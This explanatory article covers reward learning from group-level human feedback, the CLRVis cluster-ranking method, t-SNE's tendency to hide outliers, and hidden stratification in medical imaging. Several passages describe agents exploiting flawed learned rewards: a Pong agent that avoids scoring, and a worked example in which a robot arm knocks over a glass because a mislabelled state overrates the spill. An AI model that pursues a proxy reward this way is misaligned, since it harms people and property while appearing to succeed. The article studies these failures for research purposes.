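# Reward learning from group-level human feedback and how it misgeneralises

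## How a reward is learned from human judgements, singly or in groups

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) for how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Reward learning from human feedback replaces a hand-written reward with a reward model, a function that researchers fit to people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Fitting this model takes many judgements, and people's time is expensive. Group-level feedback can save time by having a person judge a set of similar situations at once and giving every member of the set the same label. This works as long as the members deserve the same label.

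### A robot arm and its reward

In Gymnasium's *Reacher*, a standard practice task for reinforcement learning, a simulated robot arm with two joints moves in a plane and has to bring its fingertip to a target. The state describes the situation at a given moment with ten numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, the two coordinates of the target, the speed at which each joint is turning, and the horizontal and vertical gaps between fingertip and target. An action is a pair of torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

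One attempt lasts 50 steps. Its full record is called a trajectory, and any run of consecutive steps within it is called a segment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

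Reacher comes with a reward formula:

reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

When the fingertip is 0.1 metres from the target and both torques are 0.5, the reward is −0.1 − 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25) = −0.15. The second term discourages violent movements.

Most tasks have no simple, exact formula for reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and notes that a simple approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Even the reward for a simulated walker takes some design. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard one as a combination of a term for survival, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort.

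Outside simulations, the true reward is whatever the person has in mind, and nobody can look it up. Researchers therefore often test reward learning on a task whose true reward is a known formula, which they hide from the learner. They use the formula to simulate a person's answers about which behaviour is better and to score the finished policy.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set out the loop that most later systems copy. For the arm it runs like this:

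1. The current policy moves the arm through many attempts, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. The system picks two segments and shows them to a person as short clips. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
3. The system fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, and the loop returns to step 1.

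The policy has access only to the reward model, not to the person's answers. The reward model produces a number for every state the arm reaches, but the person has looked at very few of those states, so the reward for the rest is an extrapolation. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, less than 1% of the agent's interactions received any feedback.

The person has to keep giving comparisons throughout training because, as the policy improves, the arm gets into states that did not occur when the person gave the early answers. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, because the policy was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the game's objective. The agent played extremely long volleys, repeating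 the same sequence of moves.

### From a choice to a number

A person's answer is a choice between two things, while the policy needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It treats the reward r as a hidden strength and turns the difference in strength into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

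Chess ratings work much the same way, estimating who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. When a and b are segments, r(a) is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps in a, and when they are single states, r(a) is the predicted reward of state a.

Suppose the reward model currently gives arm position a the value 1.0 and arm position b the value 0.2. Then exp(1.0) is 2.72, exp(0.2) is 1.22, and the predicted probability that a person prefers a is 2.72 / 3.94, or 0.69. Now the person answers. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fared, as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer:

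loss = −log P(the answer the person gave)

The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the person chose a, and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the person chose b. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimise the sum of these losses over all stored answers. Answers to which the model gave a lower probability lead to larger adjustments, in proportion to one minus that probability. An answer of "a" moves the two values apart with a weight of 0.31, and an answer of "b" moves them closer together with a weight of 0.69.

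A wrong answer can therefore add a lot to the loss. If the model scores a ten points higher than b and the person clicks on b by mistake, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, and the loss from the same mistake is about 3.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can never fix the zero point of the scale. Comparisons are also a poor record of how strongly someone prefers an option. Casper and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Option A always looks worth 1 to the evaluator, while option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, because the evaluator overlooks its merits.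 The evaluator's valuations of B average 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare behaviours much more consistently than they score them, especially on their robot tasks.

### What single comparisons cost

Each answer compares two items, and even simple behaviours need hundreds of answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons from a human rater for each of a set of standard simulated robot tasks, including Reacher. Teaching a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg took 800, and teaching a one-legged hopper to do backflips took 900. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, so 700 answers take about 35 minutes to an hour.

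Whether 700 labels is a lot depends on who provides them. For their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that saving further labels was already bringing diminishing returns. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call 700 labels labour-intensive and costly for something as basic as a robot walking forward. They have in mind tasks where the judge must be a specialist, such as a doctor. Both assessments seem right for their own case, and the argument for group labels is much stronger when the judge must be a specialist.

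Asking people to judge single states is also less efficient. A still frame carries less information than a short clip but takes nearly as long to judge, because most of the time goes into working out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues report that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

### One label for many states

A group label is one human judgement applied to every member of a set. For example, in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) let a person rank whole clusters of similar robot states against each other. If the person ranks a cluster of 20 states above a cluster of 30, a program can derive 20 × 30 = 600 comparisons of single states from that one judgement. These are called derived pairs because nobody made them individually.

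To form clusters, a program needs a measure of how similar two states are. The simplest is the distance between their lists of numbers, but how well this works depends on which numbers describe the state. Joints at 359 degrees and 1 degree are in almost the same position, but the numbers differ by 358. Using the cosine and sine of each angle, as Reacher does, removes that jump. Raw numbers are much less helpful for pictures and text, so researchers usually train a neural network to produce an embedding, which is a new list of numbers for each item, arranged so that similar items lie close together.

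Clustering then sorts the items into groups. According to Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, the aim is typically high similarity within each cluster and low similarity between clusters. *Clustering*, by Manning, Nayak and Raghavan, divides the algorithms into two families. Partitional algorithms split the collection into separate groups. Hierarchical algorithms nest small groups inside larger ones, so a person can choose how large a group to judge.

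Clustering does not use the reward, so even a perfect clustering algorithm can group states that a person would judge very differently. Group labels also assume that similar states deserve similar reward, and whether that is true depends on the task. It holds for Reacher almost by construction, because moving the fingertip by one centimetre changes the distance term by at most 0.01. It would fail if a full glass stood next to the target. Moving the fingertip a centimetre to the right of where it should be could then knock the glass over, even though the joint angles would be nearly the same.

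The assumption can also fail because the person and the program have different information. A still picture of the arm does not show how fast the joints are turning, so the person cannot tell an arm at rest on the target from an arm sweeping past it. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their robot tasks because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly.

### Three kinds of group

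So far, the groups have consisted of similar states, possibly from quite different moments and attempts. Labelling such a group good amounts to claiming that each state in it is good.

A group can also consist of consecutive states. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point within it. These states are grouped by time and need not be alike. The label "unsafe" means only that at least one state in the segment is unsafe, and most of the others may be fine.

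With language models, the items are written responses, and their closeness is measured from the model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces when the model processes a text. These activations can serve as an embedding. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) train a simple classifier on the activations from at most 500 pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one, then use it to label up to 50,000 further pairs. The classifier labels each further pair by which side of its boundary the pair falls on, and no person looks at this larger group as a whole.

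Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, group users with similar tastes and fit one reward model to each group. This is a separate problem, because their groups are made up of the people judging, not the things being judged.

### When the label does not fit

Somebody sorts laundry by colour, glances at the dark pile of twenty items and says "hot wash". Nineteen are cotton and will be fine, but the twentieth is a wool jumper, which a hot wash could shrink.

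The jumper is an outlier, a member of the cluster whose true reward differs clearly from that of the others. The purity of the pile is the share of members for which the group label is correct, here 19/20 or 0.95. Stanford NLP's definition extends this to a whole collection by assigning each cluster its most common class, counting the items for which that class is correct, and dividing by the total number of items. In its worked example, three clusters holding 17 items in total have 5, 4 and 3 members of their most common class, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

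Purity rises to 1 if every item gets its own cluster, which is a well-known loophole. When people label groups, smaller clusters can raise purity but save less time, and a person who judges clusters of one is back to judging single states and saves none. Purity also counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much damage it does.

Suppose a helper learns to do the laundry from these piles, concludes that dark clothes go in the hot wash, and next week shrinks a dark wool coat that was never in any pile. The helper has misgeneralised, which means it has extended the labels it was given to a case where the person would have judged otherwise. A reward model can do the same with new states. *GIFT* (2026), which deals with rewards for robots, gives the example of a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush. This reward may assign arbitrary values to states containing molding clay,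 even when the two objects play the same role in the task.

The jumper makes this mistake more likely, but the helper could have drawn the same conclusion from a pile that was all cotton. Casper and colleagues stress that reward models can misgeneralise even from correctly labelled data, because many functions fit the same answers. So a bad value for some state does not by itself prove that a group label was wrong.

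An agent can behave badly even when its reward model is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations even though they were trained on a correct specification. One way to check whether the policy is at fault is to run the reward model on the states in which the agent went astray. If it assigns them the low values a person would, the reward was fine and the policy learned the wrong thing from it.

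## Ranking clusters of robot states on a map: CLRVis, 2022

CLRVis turns one ranking of two clusters of robot states into hundreds of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues presented it in 2022 at a workshop on human-in-the-loop learning at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. A program places robot states as points on a two-dimensional map, where similar states should lie close together. A person then draws around groups of points and ranks the groups from best to worst.

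Zhang and colleagues report that, for the same amount of human labelling time, the method trains much better agents on some simple simulated robot tasks. There is fairly good evidence that it saves time, but much weaker evidence that it copes with outliers.

### One round of labelling

CLRVis keeps the training loop of Christiano and colleagues and changes the way the person answers. One round goes like this:

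1. The robot acts in the simulation, and the system collects 2,000 states.
2. A program gives each state an embedding by joining two lists of numbers, one from contrastive learning and one from the reward model.
3. Two standard techniques, PCA and t-SNE, reduce each embedding to two numbers, which serve as the state's position on the map.
4. The person circles groups of points with a lasso, a freehand selection tool. Each circled group becomes a cluster.
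5. The person ranks the clusters.
6. A program converts the ranking into derived pairs and fits the reward model to them. Reinforcement learning then retrains the policy on the updated reward, and the next round begins with new states.

A complication in step 1 is that a policy visits a narrower range of states as it improves. Once the arm goes straight to the target every time, nearly all the states show the fingertip close to the target, and the person has no bad states to rank them against. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a mixed policy to the data collection to keep the states diverse.

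One half of the embedding in step 2 comes from contrastive learning, which trains a neural network without human labels. The network learns to give similar embeddings to items that belong together, such as two moments a split second apart, and different embeddings to unrelated items. This half reflects what kind of situation the robot is in, but it has no connection to the task. The other half comes from the reward model, so it is connected to the task and changes as the person gives more answers. Two arm positions that the person has ranked far apart should move apart on later maps, even if they look alike.

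This arrangement could reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly treats two kinds of state alike, its half of the embedding moves them closer together on the next map, and the person becomes more likely to circle them as one cluster.

### How the map is made

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only those. If the horizontal gap between fingertip and target varies by 20 centimetres across a set of arm positions, and the vertical gap by 1 centimetre, PCA would make the horizontal gap its first axis, and dropping the vertical gap would lose little information. A state that lies far from all the others in the original data usually stays far from them after this reduction.

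t-SNE, or t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead of distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation. For each state i, the algorithm first divides a total of 1 among all the other states, giving larger shares to closer ones:

share of j = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ²) / (sum of exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ²) over all other states k)

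Here d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is a width that sets how quickly the shares fall as d grows. If σ is 1 and the other states lie at distances 1, 2 and 10, their shares are 0.82, 0.18 and practically zero.

The width σ differs from state to state. Whoever runs t-SNE chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have, and the algorithm adjusts each σ until the shares spread over about that many states. This makes σ smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

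Next, the algorithm combines the share that i gives to j and the share that j gives to i into a target closeness for each pair. On the map, the closeness of two points is proportional to 1 / (1 + distance²). The algorithm moves the points until the closeness of each pair matches its target as well as possible.

This procedure has the drawback of pulling isolated states towards the others on the map. Suppose the robot lies on its back in one of the 2,000 states, and the embedding of that state is far from all the others. Its shares still have to add up to 1, so the algorithm widens σ until the state has the usual number of neighbours, however distant they are. Its total target closeness to the other states is therefore at least half the average for all states. A point far out on the map would have a total closeness of almost zero, so the algorithm moves it inwards to better match the target.

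Bergam and colleagues proved that this happens whatever the data look like. In a large dataset, t-SNE cannot show a point separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width, and some points that were isolated in the data ended up in the middle of the others.

One of their tests used 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed the two together. In another test, they added 1,100 isolated points to 2,225 news articles on five topics. The five clusters on the t-SNE map looked as tidy as before, although a third of the points now belonged to none of them.

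Bergam and colleagues call these isolated points outliers because of their position. A state can also be an outlier in its cluster because of its reward, and such a state may well lie right next to the others. But the two kinds of outlier often coincide. For example, a robot on its back has unusual joint angles and should also get an unusually low reward. If t-SNE places that state among good ones, a person who lassos the good states will select it too. Running PCA first does not remove the problem, because the limit on t-SNE holds for any input.

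A person also cannot tell from the gap between two clusters on the map how different their states are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves all the shares unchanged, because the extra factor cancels out of the fraction. Bergam and colleagues used this to show that a dataset with well-separated clusters and one with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same t-SNE map. If PCA is applied first, the factor no longer cancels exactly, but they still obtained similar maps from data with very different degrees of separation.

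In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found the opposite failure in many datasets, which had clear clusters that t-SNE did not show correctly. Changing the settings did not help, because a map that scored better on t-SNE's objective could show the clusters worse.

None of these tests used robot states. Kompatscher and colleagues did try t-SNE on simulated robots, but they mapped whole sequences of movement instead of single states. They rejected it partly because similar behaviours often did not end up together, yet they describe the grouping on their own example map as reasonably good. They also object that a person still has to draw every group on a t-SNE map by hand. I don't think these findings rule out t-SNE for labelling.

 

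Earlier work cited by Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE keeps compact, well-separated clusters apart on the map. It is a reasonable tool for finding large groups of similar states but a poor one for spotting outliers.

### From a ranking to derived pairs

Zhang and colleagues considered two other ways to label the clusters. The person could have given each cluster a numerical score, or compared two clusters at a time.

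Clusters would have been harder to score consistently than to rank. Christiano and colleagues had already found this for single behaviours, and the problem gets worse over several rounds. A person who gives the best cluster 9 out of 10 in the first round has little room to score higher when the policy improves, and has to remember what a 9 meant. With rankings, the person only has to order the clusters in the current round.

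Comparing two clusters at a time avoids the problem of scale but makes poor use of the work of drawing them. Two clusters give only one comparison, while a ranking of five gives ten, one for each pair.

Every comparison of clusters then expands into comparisons of states. If the person ranks M clusters of S states each, the number of derived pairs is:

M × (M − 1) / 2 × S²

The number of derived pairs is on the order of M²S². Five clusters of 100 states give 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 pairs. A person answering them at 3 seconds each would need about 83 hours.

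The figure of 100,000 pairs overstates how much the reward model learns. All the pairs follow from giving 500 states one of five ranks each, so they repeat the same information many times. They also give no order for two states in the same cluster. A pair from the first and second clusters looks the same as a pair from the first and last, even if the person found the first choice difficult and the second obvious.

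A misplaced state has the wrong rank in every pair that includes it. Kompatscher and colleagues later built their training data differently.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on modified versions of three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher is the two-jointed arm, Cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Swimmer is a jointed chain that pushes itself through a fluid. In all three, the true reward was a simple function of position or angle, which suits the method because a still picture shows both.

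A program with access to the true reward did most of the labelling, standing in for a human. It discarded clusters that were small or had high variance and ranked the rest by their true average reward. Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments with five random seeds, so the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. A real person also did the labelling on two of the tasks, with three seeds.

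The baseline learned from comparisons of single states. A program made these comparisons without error, and Zhang and colleagues counted each one as 3 seconds of human time.

On Reacher, cluster ranking took 1,330 seconds of labelling time (about 22 minutes), while single comparisons took 3,345 (about 56 minutes). On Cheetah, cluster ranking took 1,800 seconds (half an hour) and single comparisons took 12,489 (almost three and a half hours). The two methods were level on Swimmer. At 3 seconds per answer, the single-comparison times correspond to 1,115 comparisons on Reacher and 4,163 on Cheetah.

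Zhang and colleagues expected accurate single comparisons to eventually match or outperform cluster rankings. This was reasonable, because every error-free answer adds correct information, while errors in the clusters could limit the reward model's accuracy however many clusters the person ranks. The single comparisons only roughly caught up.

### How strong was the baseline?

A real person comparing single states would probably have needed longer than the times above. The baseline's 3 seconds per answer was at the fast end of the contractors' range in the work of Christiano and colleagues, and those contractors also made mistakes. Depending on the task, real human feedback in that work ranged from half as efficient as error-free simulated feedback to equally efficient, except on one task where it was more efficient.

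But comparing single states is a weaker form of feedback than comparing short clips. With 700 clip comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward, including on Reacher and Cheetah. One of the researchers gave the answers for those two tasks. At the contractors' speed, 700 answers take 2,100 to 3,500 seconds. The single-state baseline on Cheetah used about six times as many comparisons.

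Cluster ranking took 1,800 seconds on Cheetah, which would be a modest saving over comparing clips. This comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues modified the tasks and the two teams trained their agents differently. Still, the sevenfold saving on Cheetah is relative to comparing single states, and there is no good reason to expect one as large over comparing clips.

### Did outliers matter?

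The results look reassuring at first. If the clusters had filled the training data with wrong pairs, a learner given error-free answers should eventually have done better. Zhang and colleagues argue along these lines that noise in the clusters had no significant effect overall.

That is a fair account of how the agents performed, but it is much weaker evidence about outliers, because outliers had little chance to cause harm in the experiments.

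One reason is that the simulated human discards clusters with a high variance. Suppose 99 of a cluster's 100 states have a true reward of −0.1 and the last has a reward of −2. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.19, almost as high as the 0.20 of a cluster split evenly between −0.1 and −0.5. A rule strict enough to discard the evenly split cluster would come close to discarding the first cluster too. If the last state has a reward of −0.5 instead, the standard deviation is only 0.04, and the cluster most likely stays.

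The simulated human tends to remove the clusters with the worst outliers and keep clusters whose outliers are mild. It can do this only because it has the true reward of every state. A real person would have to spot one bad state among 100 by eye on a map that tends to hide isolated states.

The tasks also made outliers rare, because with such smooth rewards the states in a cluster will usually have fairly similar rewards. A harder test would use a reward that changes sharply between similar states, as with the full glass next to the arm's target. Neither the map nor the person's lasso would reliably separate good states from bad ones there.

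The runs with a real person show that a person can use the map and produce rankings good enough to train on. But they don't settle the question, because they cover two tasks with three seeds each, and the rewards were just as smooth.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the finished policies but did not report how many individual states had received the wrong label. A policy can score well despite such errors, because once it has learned to reach the target, it may never again enter the region where the reward model is wrong. Counting the errors would have been easy in a simulation. A program could have compared the order of each derived pair with the order given by the true reward formula and reported the share of pairs that disagreed.

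### Later versions of the idea

Two later projects used group-level feedback for robots, but both changed the method too much to count as replications. Kompatscher and colleagues replaced the t-SNE map with a different display, let people compare groups of video clips instead of still images, and moved to more complex tasks. They also write that CLRVis had "not been evaluated by real users". This is slightly unfair, given the runs with a real person, though those runs fell well short of a user study.

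Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used clusters on a much larger scale, but only with simulated feedback. They sorted state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items. For each cluster, they computed the average state, action and true reward. They trained one reward model to predict the average reward from the average state and action, and another on comparisons between randomly chosen clusters.

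Metz and colleagues compared two kinds of cluster-based feedback with ratings, comparisons of segments, demonstrations and corrections across ten simulated environments. Cluster-based feedback generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better on Swimmer. It was also more robust to added noise than ratings and comparisons of segments in the two environments they report in detail.

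This supports the view that a reward model can learn a lot from information about clusters. It is limited evidence about CLRVis, because the label goes to one average state instead of to every member. In a cluster of 50, a state whose reward is 2 points too low lowers the average by 0.04 and never receives a wrong label of its own.

Also, no person could have given this feedback, because each label was the exact average of the true rewards. Even at 3 seconds each, 10,000 judgements would take more than eight hours. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect in the real world, and suggest the state clusters of Zhang and colleagues as one possible approach.

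The most useful result for judging CLRVis is that the correlation between learned and true rewards did not reliably predict how well an agent performed. In Ant, a four-legged walker, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, yet the agents performed poorly. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, some agents came close to expert level with learned rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one. CLRVis could therefore have scored well on Reacher and Cheetah even if its reward model was wrong about many individual states.

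## What a cluster's label does to a state that does not belong

Zhang and colleagues did not track individual misplaced states, but an invented example shows what happens to one. Suppose a full glass of water stands between a robot arm and its target. A person looks at 300 states and circles three clusters of 100 each. The fingertip is far from the target in cluster A, about halfway to it in B, and on it in C. The person ranks A below B and B below C.

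In one of the states in C, the glass is lying on its side because the arm went straight through it. The person minds spilt water far more than a missed target, so this state is worse than every state in A. But the person overlooks it because it is only one dot among 100.

The ranking produces 3 × 100 × 100 = 30,000 derived pairs. The outlier appears in 200 of them, once with each state in A and B, and wins every one when it should have lost.

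These wrong pairs make up only 0.67% of the data. A reward model that ranked the spill correctly would match 99.33% of the derived pairs, while one that treated the spill as a success could match 100%. Anyone who chose between them by testing on derived pairs would pick the wrong model.

### The outlier gets its cluster's reward

The simplest reward model is a table with a separate number for each state. Fitting it means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regulariser, which penalises large rewards. Without the penalty, the fit would never converge, because states in C are always preferred to states in B and widening the gap between their rewards would always lower the loss.

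If the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, the best fit gives a reward of −3.4 to every state in A, 0 to every state in B and 3.4 to every state in C. The outlier gets 3.4 too.

This follows from symmetry. The outlier has the same opponents and the same results as every other state in C, so swapping its reward with another member's leaves the total loss unchanged. If the two rewards differed, the swap would produce a second, equally good fit. But with this penalty there is only one best fit, so the rewards must be equal.

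If the person had noticed the spill and ranked that state below A, the same calculation would have given it a reward of about −6.1. The oversight raises its reward by 9.5, which is more than the gap between A and C.

### The order inside a cluster

There are 44,850 possible pairs of 300 states. The ranking orders 30,000 of them. In the other 14,850, both states are in the same cluster, and the person has not ranked one above the other.

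The table gives every member of a cluster the same reward. A neural network calculates the reward from a description of the state instead of storing a separate number for each state, and similar descriptions usually lead to similar rewards. The order of states within a cluster therefore depends on whatever pattern the network has learned from the differences between clusters.

This can help the person. The fingertip gets closer to the target from A to B to C, so the network may learn that closer is better. It would then rate a fingertip 1 millimetre from the target above one at 5 millimetres, although nobody compared the two. But if the arm also happens to move more slowly in each successive cluster, the derived pairs fit both patterns equally well, and the network may instead learn that slower is better and order the states in C by speed.

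The spill should rank at the bottom of C, but no derived pair places it there. The network may still rank it there, depending on what its input contains and on the other 299 states.

### When a network can separate the outlier

*Reacher* describes the arm with ten numbers, none of which refers to a glass. If the arm's position and speed are the same, the network gets identical input whether the glass is upright or spilt, so it must assign both states the same reward, however many labels it receives.

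The person may still be able to see the difference. In CLRVis, the person looked at pictures of the states, while the reward model took the simulator's numbers as input. Conversely, a state that t-SNE has misplaced on the map may have very distinctive joint angles, which the reward model can use to distinguish it.

Suppose the input gains an eleventh number, the tilt of the glass. The network could now distinguish the spill from the other states, but the comparisons don't train it to give the spill a lower reward. The spill is the only one of the 300 states with a tilted glass, and it wins all its comparisons. The network can ignore the tilt and reward the spill for being on target, or it can learn to reward a tilted glass. The spill gets a high reward in both cases.

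The outcome is different if the person has spotted other spills. Suppose 20 of the states in A also show the fingertip on the target and the glass on its side. They appear in 4,000 derived pairs and lose every one. Half of those losses are against C, where the fingertip is just as close to the target, so they can be explained by the glass's tilt but not by distance. A network that learns to penalise a tilted glass will tend to give the outlier a low reward too, despite its label.

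To fit the outlier's 200 wrong pairs, the network would then have to treat one state differently from 20 others that look almost identical to it. A small or strongly regularised network is unlikely to do this, but a large one may memorise the exception if it trains for long enough.

The 20 spills would help much less if the fingertip were far from the target in all of them. Distance alone would then explain why they lose, and the network could fit their labels without using the tilt.

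### Corrections are outvoted

Suppose the person later notices the spill and correctly ranks it below ten states in A. For simplicity, we consider only the comparisons with A and keep A's reward fixed. There are now 100 wrong pairs and 10 correct ones.

Without a penalty, the Bradley-Terry model matches the observed share of wins. The outlier has won 100 of 110 comparisons, so its predicted chance of beating a state in A is 0.91, and its reward is higher than A's by

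ln(100 / 10) = 2.3

Bringing the spill level with A would take 100 correct answers, and putting it below A would take one more. At 3 seconds each, that is about five minutes for one state out of 300, and the 100 wrong pairs with B would remain.

Giving direct judgements more weight would be much quicker. If each one counted as much as 20 derived pairs, the ten corrections would count as 200, and the spill would end up 0.7 below A. The extra weight is reasonable because the person looked at those ten pairs, whereas all 100 wrong pairs come from a single ranking. Removing the spill from C would be even better because it would delete all 200 wrong pairs at once, but both remedies require someone to find the spill first.

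### Why more data does not help

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If someone judged all 30,000 pairs individually and got 10% of them wrong at random, they would make 15 times as many errors as the cluster ranking contains. The spill would still lose about 180 of its 200 comparisons and get a low reward. Winning even half of them would take a result 19 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible.

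Independent errors like these tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows, but the errors from a group label accumulate because they are all in the same direction. If each cluster had 200 states, the overlooked spill would appear in 400 pairs, all of them wrong.

Common safeguards against labelling mistakes work best on random errors. Christiano and colleagues allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time. If the model gives a pair's recorded answer a probability of only 1%, that pair's weight in updating the rewards is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.15 with the allowance. The lower weight would help a network that has learned from 20 other spills that a tilted glass is bad, because it makes the outlier's label easier to ignore, but it would not help the table, where no other evidence contradicts the label.

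Some methods also look for wrong labels. RIME, for example, treats a comparison as suspect when it strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests RIME on simulated robots with 10% to 40% of the comparisons reversed. The errors were random in some runs and depended on the behaviours in the pair in others.

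One kind of systematic error, which reversed the comparisons the reward model was least certain about, did more damage than random errors on a two-legged runner but less on a two-legged walker. With 30% of comparisons reversed, the runner's average true return was 473 with random errors and 182 with systematic ones. With 40% reversed, it was 309 with random errors and 2 with systematic ones. The walker's average return, with 30% reversed, was 363 with random errors and 498 with systematic ones. Each figure is an average over five runs that varied a great deal.

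Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret images, judge a cart-and-pole balancing task. It got 46% of the comparisons wrong, close to guessing, yet the agent did far better than with the same share of random errors (a return of −201, compared with −2,237). Most of the mistakes involved images that looked nearly identical, so the learned reward was still right about most situations.

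Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones. Confusing two states of almost equal value does little harm, and a state that is slightly worse than the rest of C but still better than everything in B creates no wrong pairs. The spill is a bad case because its wrong pairs involve states of very different value. None of these experiments reproduces it exactly, since they reversed far more comparisons and the reversals were not all about one state.

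### How policy training makes a rare mistake common

The spill is one labelled state in 300, but training the policy can make it much more common. Suppose the arm has 50 steps per attempt and needs 20 to reach the target around the glass, but only 10 if it goes straight through. Using the rewards from the table, let each step on the way count as −3.4 and each step on the target as 3.4, whether or not the glass has fallen over.

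| Route | Predicted return | Return if a spill counts as −6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the glass | 20 × (−3.4) + 30 × 3.4 = 34 | 34 |
| Through the glass | 10 × (−3.4) + 40 × 3.4 = 102 | 10 × (−3.4) + 40 × (−6.1) = −278 |

A policy that maximises predicted reward will go through the glass every time. It will then spend 80% of the attempt (40 of its 50 steps) in the kind of state that made up 0.33% of the labelled data.

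The spill needed only a shorter route and the same reward as the other states in C. If the network overrated the spill further, the incentive to knock over the glass would be even stronger.

The opposite mistake is usually less serious. If a good state ends up in A by accident, the policy will tend to avoid it, but it can normally reach other good states instead.

Further rounds of feedback may correct the problem. Once the policy knocks over the glass in every attempt, the next map will be full of spills, and the person will probably notice and rank them low. This works only if the person can see the glass, the reward model's input includes it, and labelling continues during policy training. Outside a simulation, the arm will also have broken some glasses before the feedback corrects the policy.

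### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured a related problem on real data in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a neural network that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the X-ray.

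A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain and measured the network's AUC on each group. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

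| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already receiving treatment. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification: a class contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model may perform very differently.

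As with the spill, one label covers cases that differ in an important way, and good average performance hides the failure on the smaller group. A network can also use the wrong feature when that feature fits most of the labels. A later study, *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, left out images with drains and marked where the pneumothorax was. Its systems reached AUCs above 0.94. It used different patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that networks can learn to detect the condition itself when they can't use the drain as a shortcut.

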